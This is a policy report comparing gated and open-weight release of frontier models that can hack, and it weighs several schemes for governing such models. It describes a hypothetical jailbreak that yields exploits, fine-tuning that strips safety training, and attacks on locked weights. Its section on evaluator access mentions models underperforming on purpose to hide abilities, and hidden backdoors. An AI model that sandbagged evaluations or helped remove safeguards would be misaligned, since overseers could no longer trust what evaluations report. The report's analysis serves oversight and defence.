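A two-day review is fine for planned work but far too slow during an attack, when a defender may first discover that the model won't analyse the attacker's code. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model in that situation. Organisations can avoid the delay by applying before they need access, but those with no security staff are the least likely to think of it.

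Anthropic warns that verified users may still be blocked from doing work their tier allows. It also approves internal use and client services separately, so a security firm needs further approval before it can use its access for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

These delays can determine which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that competitive advantage in the industry used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. A firm that waits two months for approval may lose customers to one that got access earlier, even if its staff are better.

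### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that vetted defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use them. Project Glasswing is the main test of this argument. Its June expansion added companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. By the time of the expansion, according to Anthropic, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software.

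Outsiders can't check most of that figure, because companies rarely publish the flaws in their own products. More is known about Anthropic's parallel effort to scan open-source software with the model. Anthropic described that effort in a May update, and Openwall's security mailing list (2026) recorded the figures for reports and repairs on May 22.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates the model found | 23,019 |
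| Candidates it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, at any severity | 1,596 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments and found that 91% of the candidates they checked were real. That is impressive for an automated tool, since false alarms are usually the main complaint. The model overrated severity, however, as only 62% were high or critical. Anthropic extrapolated that rate to all 6,202 candidates and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes the unchecked candidates are as likely to be serious as the checked ones, which would be wrong if the reviewers had started with the most convincing.

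Far fewer flaws have been repaired than found. Six weeks after Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the candidate flaws to anyone. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but noted that almost none had been patched. He also found "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without details.

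Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details secret, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why its figures disagree. When the security company VulnCheck later compared them, Anthropic's public dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed list showed only 202 as fixed. Even the lower number is twice the count from May, so repairs were continuing, but nobody outside can say how fast.

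The clearest measured benefit comes from Firefox, whose maintainer, Mozilla, counted the bugs itself. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 of the bugs addressed in Firefox 150, including 180 that Mozilla rated high severity. An earlier project with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April.

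Mozilla could absorb so many reports because it already had the machinery to remove duplicates, test patches and ship updates. Most open-source projects have nothing like it. Pesoli and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of what an accepted fix costs:

cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*)

*G* is the cost of generating candidate reports, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing patches and tests, and *T* of the maintainers' review and release work. *N* is the number of candidates, and *s* is the share that are real.

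Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $10 each and 90% are real. Checking each candidate takes two hours and fixing each real flaw takes ten, at $100 an hour. The total is $1.11 million, or about $1,230 for each of the 900 fixes. If the model were free, the cost per fix would fall by only $11. Nearly all the expense is skilled human time, so a better model helps mainly if it makes checking and patching faster.

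Giving more people access doesn't relieve this bottleneck, whether the developer adds members to a gated service or offers the model to everyone. Any paying customer has been able to use Fable to look for flaws since September, so maintainers will probably receive even more reports.

Anthropic donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced $35 million in Claude credits for patching and for automating repairs. The credits can pay for a model to draft thousands of patches, but a maintainer still has to read each one and decide whether it is safe to ship.

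## What open release provides that a gated service does not

Anthropic's gated service consists of Fable, which blocks some requests from the public, and Mythos, which gives verified users more access. Most users would gain little if Anthropic sold Mythos to anyone, but they would gain much more from open weights, because users never control a hosted model.

### The debate before Mythos

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and others argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could still keep many of the benefits of open-sourcing in other ways. With staged release, a developer widens access step by step and watches for problems. Gated access lets vetted people study a model that the public can't download.

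In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others asked how much published weights add to the harm people can already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. They called this the marginal risk, and found too little evidence to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls this risk unclear.

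The marginal approach can also hide a trend. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total.

The safety group Concordia AI wrote that framework with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a stake in open release. The framework cites the International AI Safety Report for the claim that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits that claim to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", so the claim does not cover a model with Mythos's hacking ability.

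According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that Seger, who now works at the Tony Blair Institute, sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. Gating can't provide that benefit, because the developer keeps control no matter how many users it approves.

### Seven functions compared

| Function | Does gating replace general availability? | Does gating replace open weights? | Main evidence |
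| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use by ordinary developers | Almost fully | Mostly | Fable and Mythos score nearly the same on most work, and most customers need a hosted service anyway |
| Price competition | Fully | Not by itself | Anyone with enough chips can sell access to published weights |
| Defence of small organisations | Partly | Partly | Anyone can look for flaws with Fable, but writing an exploit to prove one requires verification |
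| Privacy and self-hosting | Partly | Privacy partly, self-hosting not at all | The developer runs the model and needs logs to catch misuse |
| Adaptation by further training | Partly | Partly | Some hosted services allow it, but it can remove safeguards |
| Protection from sudden withdrawal | Neither protects users | Not at all | The June shutdown closed Fable and Mythos together |
| Independent safety research | Partly, with deeper access for a few | Partly | Outside evaluators had not tried full access to a closed model by January 2026 |

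### Everyday use and price

Most developers lose little to the gate, since Fable is nearly as good as Mythos at most work and costs the same.

Having the weights wouldn't help many of these developers either. Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that customers buy a whole service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also need computers to run the model, software that connects it to their tools and data, and a supplier who is liable when something goes wrong. Even Moonshot, which trained the open-weight Kimi K3, ran short of computing capacity within days of launching it in July and had to pause new subscriptions.

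Some people can't use a hosted service. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on phones with no signal. But their model is small enough to fit on a phone, so the example supports publishing small models much more than it supports publishing frontier models. There is also little evidence of wider economic benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, and inferred their value from older research on open science and open-source software.

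Open weights do more for ordinary users through price. The developer of a closed model sets its price, but any company with enough chips can host a published one, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Taboga compares what it cost to put several models through the same set of tests:

| Model | Weights | Cost of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |
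| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 |

Kimi K3 cost less than half as much as Fable 5 but was less than half as fast. The cheapest model was xAI's Grok 4.5, a hosted service, so closed developers can undercut one another without anyone publishing weights.

Running a model privately can save even more. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (2026) describes a system for deciding whether two listings are for the same product. Its developers replaced GPT-5.4 with a copy of Qwen 3.6 on their own machines. The two models were equally precise, and GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the true matches, but it cost about seven times as much per comparison. This is only one task, but companies rarely need the best model for such narrow, repetitive work.

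Users of gated services may also benefit from this competition. By November Anthropic had cut Fable's price per token by 20% from its June level, though nobody outside the company knows how much of the cut was due to competition from open-weight models. Taboga estimates that the four leading US developers' closed models handled 64% of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. Their absolute use still grew nearly fortyfold, so cheap open models took most of the growth without driving customers away from closed ones.

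### Defence of small organisations

A small company can already use Fable to look for flaws in its own code, and can get patches through Claude Security. To confirm a flaw with a working exploit, it has to apply for verification, which general availability would not require. But verification can reach many people. Pesoli and colleagues note that OpenAI was already expanding its programme in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

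Defenders can use an open-weight model without applying for access. This matters most during an attack, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused its requests. The best open-weight models are also good at finding vulnerabilities, the task defenders need most. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by the German news site KIberblick (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of this task, compared with 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both at writing exploits.

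But GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 GB of memory to run, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A small organisation could rent access from another company that hosts the model, but it would then depend on that company.

Pesoli and colleagues warn that a cheaper model can also cost more overall if more of its reports are wrong. Suppose checking each reported flaw takes $200 worth of a person's time. If a hosted model charges $10 per report and 90% of its reports are real, each confirmed flaw costs about $233, compared with about $667 for a free local model whose reports are real only 30% of the time. Pesoli and colleagues therefore recommend using open-weight models for parts of the work, such as first-pass filtering or analysing private code that must stay on site, and paying for frontier models where their better reasoning justifies the price.

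### Privacy, retraining and withdrawal

When a hospital runs a model on its own computers, patient records never leave them. With a hosted service, the hospital has to send the records to someone else and rely on a contract to protect them. Anthropic's planned system, which keeps logs in the customer's own cloud account, would narrow this difference, but Anthropic would still run the model. Monitoring is also a gated service's best defence against stolen and resold accounts, so gated access requires some loss of privacy.

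An activist whose government can demand a company's records has good reason to avoid hosted services, whatever the contract says. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates, though, in calling open-weight models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. Banks and public bodies may prefer a hosted model because, as Taboga points out, they need a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded file doesn't come with one.

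Retraining also depends heavily on having the weights. A company that has them can train the model further on its own documents, or teach it a language that the developer neglected, and keep the result. The licence for GLM-5.3 permits retraining and commercial use, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). It requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

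Some hosted services also allow retraining. For example, customers have been able to retrain OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. This is risky for a gated service because retraining can override a model's refusals even when the developer keeps the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, even harmless training data can do this by accident. A developer that restricts access to a model's hacking skills would therefore have to check what customers train on and test each customised version. A developer could skip these checks by making the model generally available without a gate, but it would have to accept the risk.

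Neither kind of hosted service protects a user from losing the model. In June a government order shut down Fable and Mythos for everyone, and Anthropic can close a verified user's access whenever it sees a violation. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that even governments should prefer open weights, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the government already holds. Holding the weights would address the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might change Claude or cut it off, but it wouldn't give the Pentagon the next version, which the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon would need.

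### What outside researchers can establish

Independent researchers need different things from a model than customers do. To find out whether a model is dangerous, they may want to remove its refusals, retrain it or examine its internal workings. They can do all of this without asking anyone if the weights are published, but none of it if the model is only generally available as a service.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators of closed models. The developer could provide most of this access through an interface while keeping the weights on its servers.

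| Level | What evaluators can do | What they can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model before release, including versions without refusals or filters, and read its reasoning | That certain dangers or jailbreaks exist, but not that others are absent |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities behind its answers, and see how the safeguard classifiers respond | How dangerous the model could become with more training, and where its safeguards are weak |
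| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, test the classifiers separately, and read full internal reports | Whether the model is likely to be hiding abilities or harmful behaviour, and whether the developer's claims hold up |

At AL1, evaluators see only the model's outputs. If the model writes a working exploit, they know it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because they may have prompted it badly or it may have underperformed on purpose. Trying many prompts reduces the first problem but can't eliminate it, since evaluators can't try every possible prompt.

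AL2 makes rare behaviour much easier to measure. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability of each token can directly calculate how likely that answer is. Retraining the model also gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of it.

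AL3 can reveal things that don't appear in a model's answers, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Researchers have used AL3 methods successfully on models with public weights, but by January 2026 no outside evaluators had tried them on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much security risk.

Outside testers need time as much as access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. That is too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so deeper access would have been of limited use.

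AL3 would give researchers a breakdown of the training data and the developer's own test results, which published weights don't include and open-weight developers often keep private. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Even so, an evaluator at any of these levels needs the developer's permission, and the developer may retire the model before anyone can repeat the work. With published weights, even a student to whom no company would give access can test a claim years later. But the student's findings would be about models such as GLM or Kimi, and may not hold for Claude. For research on the most capable models, graded access would therefore be better than waiting for someone to publish comparable weights.

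### Why published weights are permanent

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises five properties that Kapoor and others identified in open-weight models. More people can get the models, customise them and run them locally, and the developer can neither take them back nor monitor their use. The last two properties are valuable to a hospital worried about another shutdown, but they are dangerous when the user is a criminal, and a developer can't remove them only for criminals.

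Technical safeguards do little to change this. Tse and colleagues report that training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, but others recovered the knowledge by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most criminals don't need these skills, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and put the altered model online for everyone else.

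Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, works better, but a user can still give the model the missing information while it is running. A developer that discovers a flaw after publication can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

Since a developer can publish a hosted model later but can't recall a published one, there is some value in waiting. Suppose publishing the weights would benefit users by an amount *B* each month. If another month of hosted testing has a probability *r* of revealing a danger that would have caused harm *H*, and the developer would then cancel publication, waiting is worthwhile when:

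*r* × *H* > *B*

If the harm would be 1,000 times the monthly benefit, the developer should wait another month if testing in that month has more than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. This doesn't justify waiting forever, because *r* usually falls as testing continues without finding anything. *H* should include only the harm that publication would add, so it is small if an equally dangerous model is already available to download. This is Kapoor's point about marginal risk.

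This reasoning supports staged release, which Seger and others proposed. Z.ai did this on a small scale when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for 11 or 14 days (reports differ). The delay could help catch only the problems that testers found in that time. In September Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Even if Z.ai came to agree, it could no longer do much about copies already downloaded.

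### Weights with a locked part

A developer might avoid this choice if it could publish a model's weights while keeping the model's dangerous abilities locked. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) proposes a design called Tiered Language Models, in which everyone downloads the same file and approved users also receive a secret key that unlocks extra abilities.

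Earlier versions of this idea put a password in the prompt, which gave weak protection because an attacker could retrain the model to behave as if the password were there. In a tiered model, the key is a list of which weights, about 5% of the total, to swap with each other. The published file works as an ordinary public model until the user's computer makes the swaps, which give it more abilities.

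Shuffling the weights of a normal model would wreck it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start:

1. **Joint training on public text.** The developer trains both arrangements on the same text but adjusts the movable 5% only to suit the keyed one. The public arrangement can improve only through the other 95%, so it learns not to depend on the movable weights.
2. **Private training.** The developer freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement.

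Changing the movable weights could still affect the public model, so the second stage minimises two things together:

total loss = keyed model's error on private data + *β* × change in the public model

The second term measures how far the public model's predictions have moved since the end of the first stage. A larger *β* protects the public model more but leaves less freedom to teach the keyed model.

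El Feghali and colleagues trained two small models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and used harmless abilities in place of dangerous ones.

| Private ability | With the key | Without the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | Improved steadily | Did not improve |
| Following instructions | Won over 85% of comparisons | Won about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | Recalled all of them | Recalled none |

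The method also adds little computation to training. Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step increased computation by about 5%, and the smaller model needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary one on public text.

El Feghali and colleagues then tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. First, they retrained the public version on half of the biographies, but it recalled none of the others. Next, they applied part of the key, which recovered almost nothing until they used more than 90% of it. Finally, they looked for unusual weights, which helped them identify with moderate accuracy which weights the key moves, but not where each one goes.

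They did not test a systematic search for the right swaps, an analysis of the model's internal activity, or such methods combined with the traces they had found in the weights. They also do not prove mathematically that the lock is secure, and a frontier model hundreds or thousands of times larger might leak in new ways. An attacker with a downloaded copy can keep trying for years, using any new methods invented in that time.

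The biographies are also an easy case for the defender because their facts are invented, so knowing half of them doesn't help anyone work out the rest. Hacking can be learned from examples, so an attacker could ignore the lock and teach the public version the missing skill by training it on enough of them. Hacking is also hard to separate from the general coding ability that the developer would want the public model to have.

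The key would also be very easy to leak, because for a model with 200 billion parameters it would take up only about 540 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If 50 organisations hold the key and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak within three years is 78%. A leaked key would permanently unlock every downloaded copy of the model, whereas a developer can close a leaked account on a hosted service.

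A developer could avoid leaks by outsiders if it kept the key and offered the unlocked version only as a hosted service. The public could then download and adapt everything except the locked abilities, and verified users would have the same arrangement as with Mythos. But the public file would still contain the locked abilities. Publishing a separate model that never had them would be safer, and developers can already do that.

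## Who should run the gate, and by what rules

Someone has to decide who may use a restricted model and when to take it off sale. In April 2026 Anthropic decided alone, and in June the Commerce Department overruled it without publishing any criteria. Critics of both arrangements have proposed replacements, which differ on who decides, by what standard, how fast, with what right of appeal, and whether every developer faces the same rules.

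To compare the proposals, suppose a developer releases a frontier model to the public as a paid hosted service and keeps the weights. Three days later, a trusted security team privately reports a jailbreak. When a user words requests in a certain way, the model writes working exploits for five kinds of flaw in web software, usually on the second try. Other public models can do this only with a lot of expert help.

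### Measuring how bad a bypass is

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, using the four criteria it had announced with Fable's return. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. The levels run from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

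The hypothetical bypass might score like this:

| Criterion | Facts of the case | Score | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Experts work much faster than with other public models | 3 out of 4 | Zero if other public models could do the same |
| Breadth | It works on five kinds of flaw | High | Zero if it worked on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Two tries produce a finished exploit | High | Lower if it took skilled prompting and many retries |
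| Discoverability | Only a trusted team knows the technique | Zero | Full marks if someone posted it online |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. This bypass would rate well above CJS-0, and higher still if the technique leaked. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0.

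Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. This protects against a developer trying to argue a bad score down later, but it doesn't stop the developer from choosing low scores in the first place.

The scale would settle some of what the two sides argued about in June. They would at least have to say whether they disagreed about what the bypass could do, how many tasks it worked on, or how easily others could find it. Capability gain would still be contentious, because it depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been serious,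 but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The draft gives its highest capability-gain scores to jailbreaks that help experts, but one that helps thousands of amateurs run simple attacks could do more damage in total. The breadth and ease scores would capture some of that danger. Even if the scores were agreed, a government using a company's scale would still have to decide which level justifies taking a product away from millions of people.

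A scale is useful only if findings reach someone who can score them. Anthropic opened a channel for reports about Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers warn other affected developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that the channel pays nothing and covers only hacking, and that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in another company's model may therefore have nowhere obvious to send it.

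Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The rating could give developers a common vocabulary, but it is still a proposal from the industry whose products it would grade.

### Leaving the decision to the developer

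If the developer decides, it can act within hours. It knows the model, controls the classifiers and can see from its logs whether anyone has already used a given jailbreak. Anthropic promised to start deploying fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to staff its main reporting channels around the clock.

But the developer also loses money if it suspends the model, so it has a reason to judge the bypass minor. A hospital that thinks the developer is being careless, or a customer who thinks it is being too careful, has nobody to appeal to. Another developer with the same problem might make the opposite decision.

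Choosing who gets a dangerous model first is even harder to leave to a company. If a developer wanted democracies to repair their systems before the model went on general sale, it would have to decide which countries count as democracies, what to do about an ally whose government is weakening its courts, and whom to supply when two rivals both claim to govern a country. A simpler rule, such as serving "credible defenders" first, still depends on who judges credibility. Staff in San Francisco will most easily think of companies that Americans rely on, while people in a small country may trust their own government's cybersecurity agency more.

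Published criteria and a duty to explain refusals would make companies' decisions less arbitrary, but the people affected would still have no say in the criteria. Giving them a say is the main reason to involve a public body.

### Amodei's power to block

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a law that would let the government stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which need safety certification before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model or reverse its release. It could not use the power for any other purpose, and the law would have to guard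 against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's legislative framework, also proposes fines based on a developer's worldwide revenue that increase with repeated violations. It suggests that lawmakers could start with lighter rules and strengthen them as models and tests improve.

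In the test case, requiring an outside assessment would be the biggest change from June. Officials couldn't block the model solely because of a phone call from a rival or an investor. But the essay sets no deadline for the assessment, and a dangerous technique might spread while the evaluators worked. Evaluators who had tested the model before launch could probably check the report much faster than newcomers.

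The rules would cover only models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The computing threshold is low for a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took twice that amount. The rules would therefore exempt small companies mainly through the financial thresholds.

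That protects startups, but a developer with modest revenue could publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking, and the law would not apply however dangerous the model was. A distilled model might also fall below the computing threshold. Regulators use computing power because they can measure it before training, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. It would be safer to treat a high computing figure as a reason to test a model, without treating a low one as proof of safety.

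A US law would also have little power over a developer abroad that publishes weights. Belfield suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on submitting to oversight. This could work for companies that still need to buy American-designed chips for their next model, but it can't affect weights that are already online.

#### The November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

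The embedded evaluators are the part most relevant to a bypass reported on the third day. They would already have access to the model and could see the developer's tests, so a regulator would not have to choose between the company's account and that of whoever reported the bypass. Their independence would depend on who hired them and whether they could contact the regulator without the company's permission.

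The speed limit applies to internal use and need not delay sales to the public. Under the proposed law, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. The difference is large compared with the time between the company's releases. Fable 5 was its newest public model for only 84 days, so a 90-day wait starting at launch would have prevented Fable 5 from helping with any work on its replacement before that replacement went on sale.

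That delay could limit the advantage a developer gets from keeping a model to itself, which a rule about public release can't do. But it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about a jailbreak in a product that customers already use.

### Rasser's graded remedies

The June order left officials with a choice between tolerating a bypass and making a model unavailable. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new federal agency that could choose something in between. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, matches four findings with four responses:

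| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who would misuse the model | Conditional sale, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review, consultation across agencies |

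Every frontier model would undergo a 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. If someone reported a credible and acute threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to publish or at least write down its reasons within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts could review the decision. The same process would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other developer of comparable models.

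Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already have results from the pre-launch review. It would only have to find out whether one specific claim was true and whether it changed the overall assessment.

The hypothetical bypass seems to belong in the third row because it exposes a dangerous skill that the safeguards were supposed to block. If the agency accepted the report on day three, it could confirm the bypass by day six and order the developer to switch off exploit-writing for unverified users. The model could stay available for other work while the developer trained a better classifier.

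The time limits alone would not guarantee less disruption than in June. An order that lasted 30 days before the agency explained it would outlast the 18-day export controls. Customers would be better off mainly because the agency could restrict less of the model. That works only if the developer can block one skill without disabling the rest, which it may not be able to do within three days.

Rasser would build the agency from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, but Rasser cites estimates that it needs $84 million to $100 million a year. Without that money, the agency would either miss its deadlines and lose its orders, or rely on the developers' own tests.

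The commerce secretary, who signed the June order, can also dismiss CAISI's leaders at will. Rasser therefore wants fixed and staggered terms, public findings, several competing evaluators and rules against moving directly between the agency and the industry. Although these measures can't make the agency immune to politics, they would force an official who wanted to favour one company to leave a written record and get past a court, neither of which was necessary in June.

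Foreign customers would still depend on American decisions. Rasser hopes allied governments will join a system in which each accepts the others' security evaluations, starting with CAISI's existing network of ten governments. That could save developers from repeating tests, but it wouldn't give allies a vote on a shutdown. The US government tries to avoid this kind of dependence when it is the customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a June 5 presidential memorandum that told security agencies to ensure no company could disable an AI system US forces depend on. A week later, the government made Anthropic cut off allies that were using Mythos for their own security.

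### Tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain want independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide in advance who may use which kind of system. Their first tier, for learning, allows anonymous use and downloadable weights. The tier for research and development requires users to identify themselves and places stricter controls on more capable models. Frontier models belong in the top tier, where weights stay private and vetted organisations can use the models only through recorded access.

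A system gets a separate rating for its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in the field where people use it, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four ratings determines the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

Suppose a coding assistant rates 2 for capability, 1 for its field, 1 for its use, and 3 for its ability to work unsupervised for long periods and take actions outside the conversation. It belongs in tier 3 because the highest rating sets the tier. Averaging the ratings would give 1.75 and hide the one property that makes the assistant risky. However, a single high rating can put a fairly weak system out of most people's reach.

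Under these rules, the test case would be less dangerous because a frontier model could not go on general sale. Only vetted organisations could use the jailbreak, and logs would record which of them had. Since testers had shown that the model's safeguards didn't hold, the regulator would also limit it to the narrowest access its tier allows until the developer supplied new evidence.

But the same rules would have kept Fable 5 from the public even if nobody had found a jailbreak, because Toh and Jain define their top tier by a model's abilities. Good safeguards can only improve the terms of access within that tier. This seems too strict for a product whose classifiers block most of the dangerous requests. A regulator could instead rate the public service and the unrestricted model separately, as Anthropic in effect did when it sold one model as two products, Fable and Mythos.

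Toh and Jain concede that tiers concentrate capability among those who qualify, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway. They don't describe a way for users or developers to appeal a rating. Such a scheme would need an appeals process, because a body that sorts every system and every user would make far more decisions than one that steps in only after a problem.

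### Withdrawal under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already includes a power to withdraw general-purpose models. It applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based, and has extra rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic later proposed the same figure, but with financial thresholds as well.

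A withdrawal could proceed as follows:

1. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, asks the developer for documents. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model.
2. If the documents are not enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API or to source code.
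3. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case.
4. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't do so faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

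The developer has a right to know the exact grounds for a measure and normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can act immediately and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

If these rules had applied to the order of June 12, the ordinary ten working days would have run until June 26. That is much too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using, so the outcome would depend on whether the Commission treated the report as urgent. Only a trusted team knows about the hypothetical bypass, so there is a good case for using the ten days to negotiate a repair. In June, Commerce had no clear procedure for the remedy in step three, a binding promise.

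Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not enforce these rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, so it could not have used the withdrawal power during the Fable dispute. The power would also be much less effective against an open-weight release, because it wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

The schemes compare as follows on the five points:

| Scheme | Who decides | Standard | Time | Appeal | Same rules for all? |
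| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company discretion | The developer | Its own | No limit | None | No |
| Order of June 12 | The commerce secretary | Unpublished | Immediate, with no end date | A lawsuit | It named one company |
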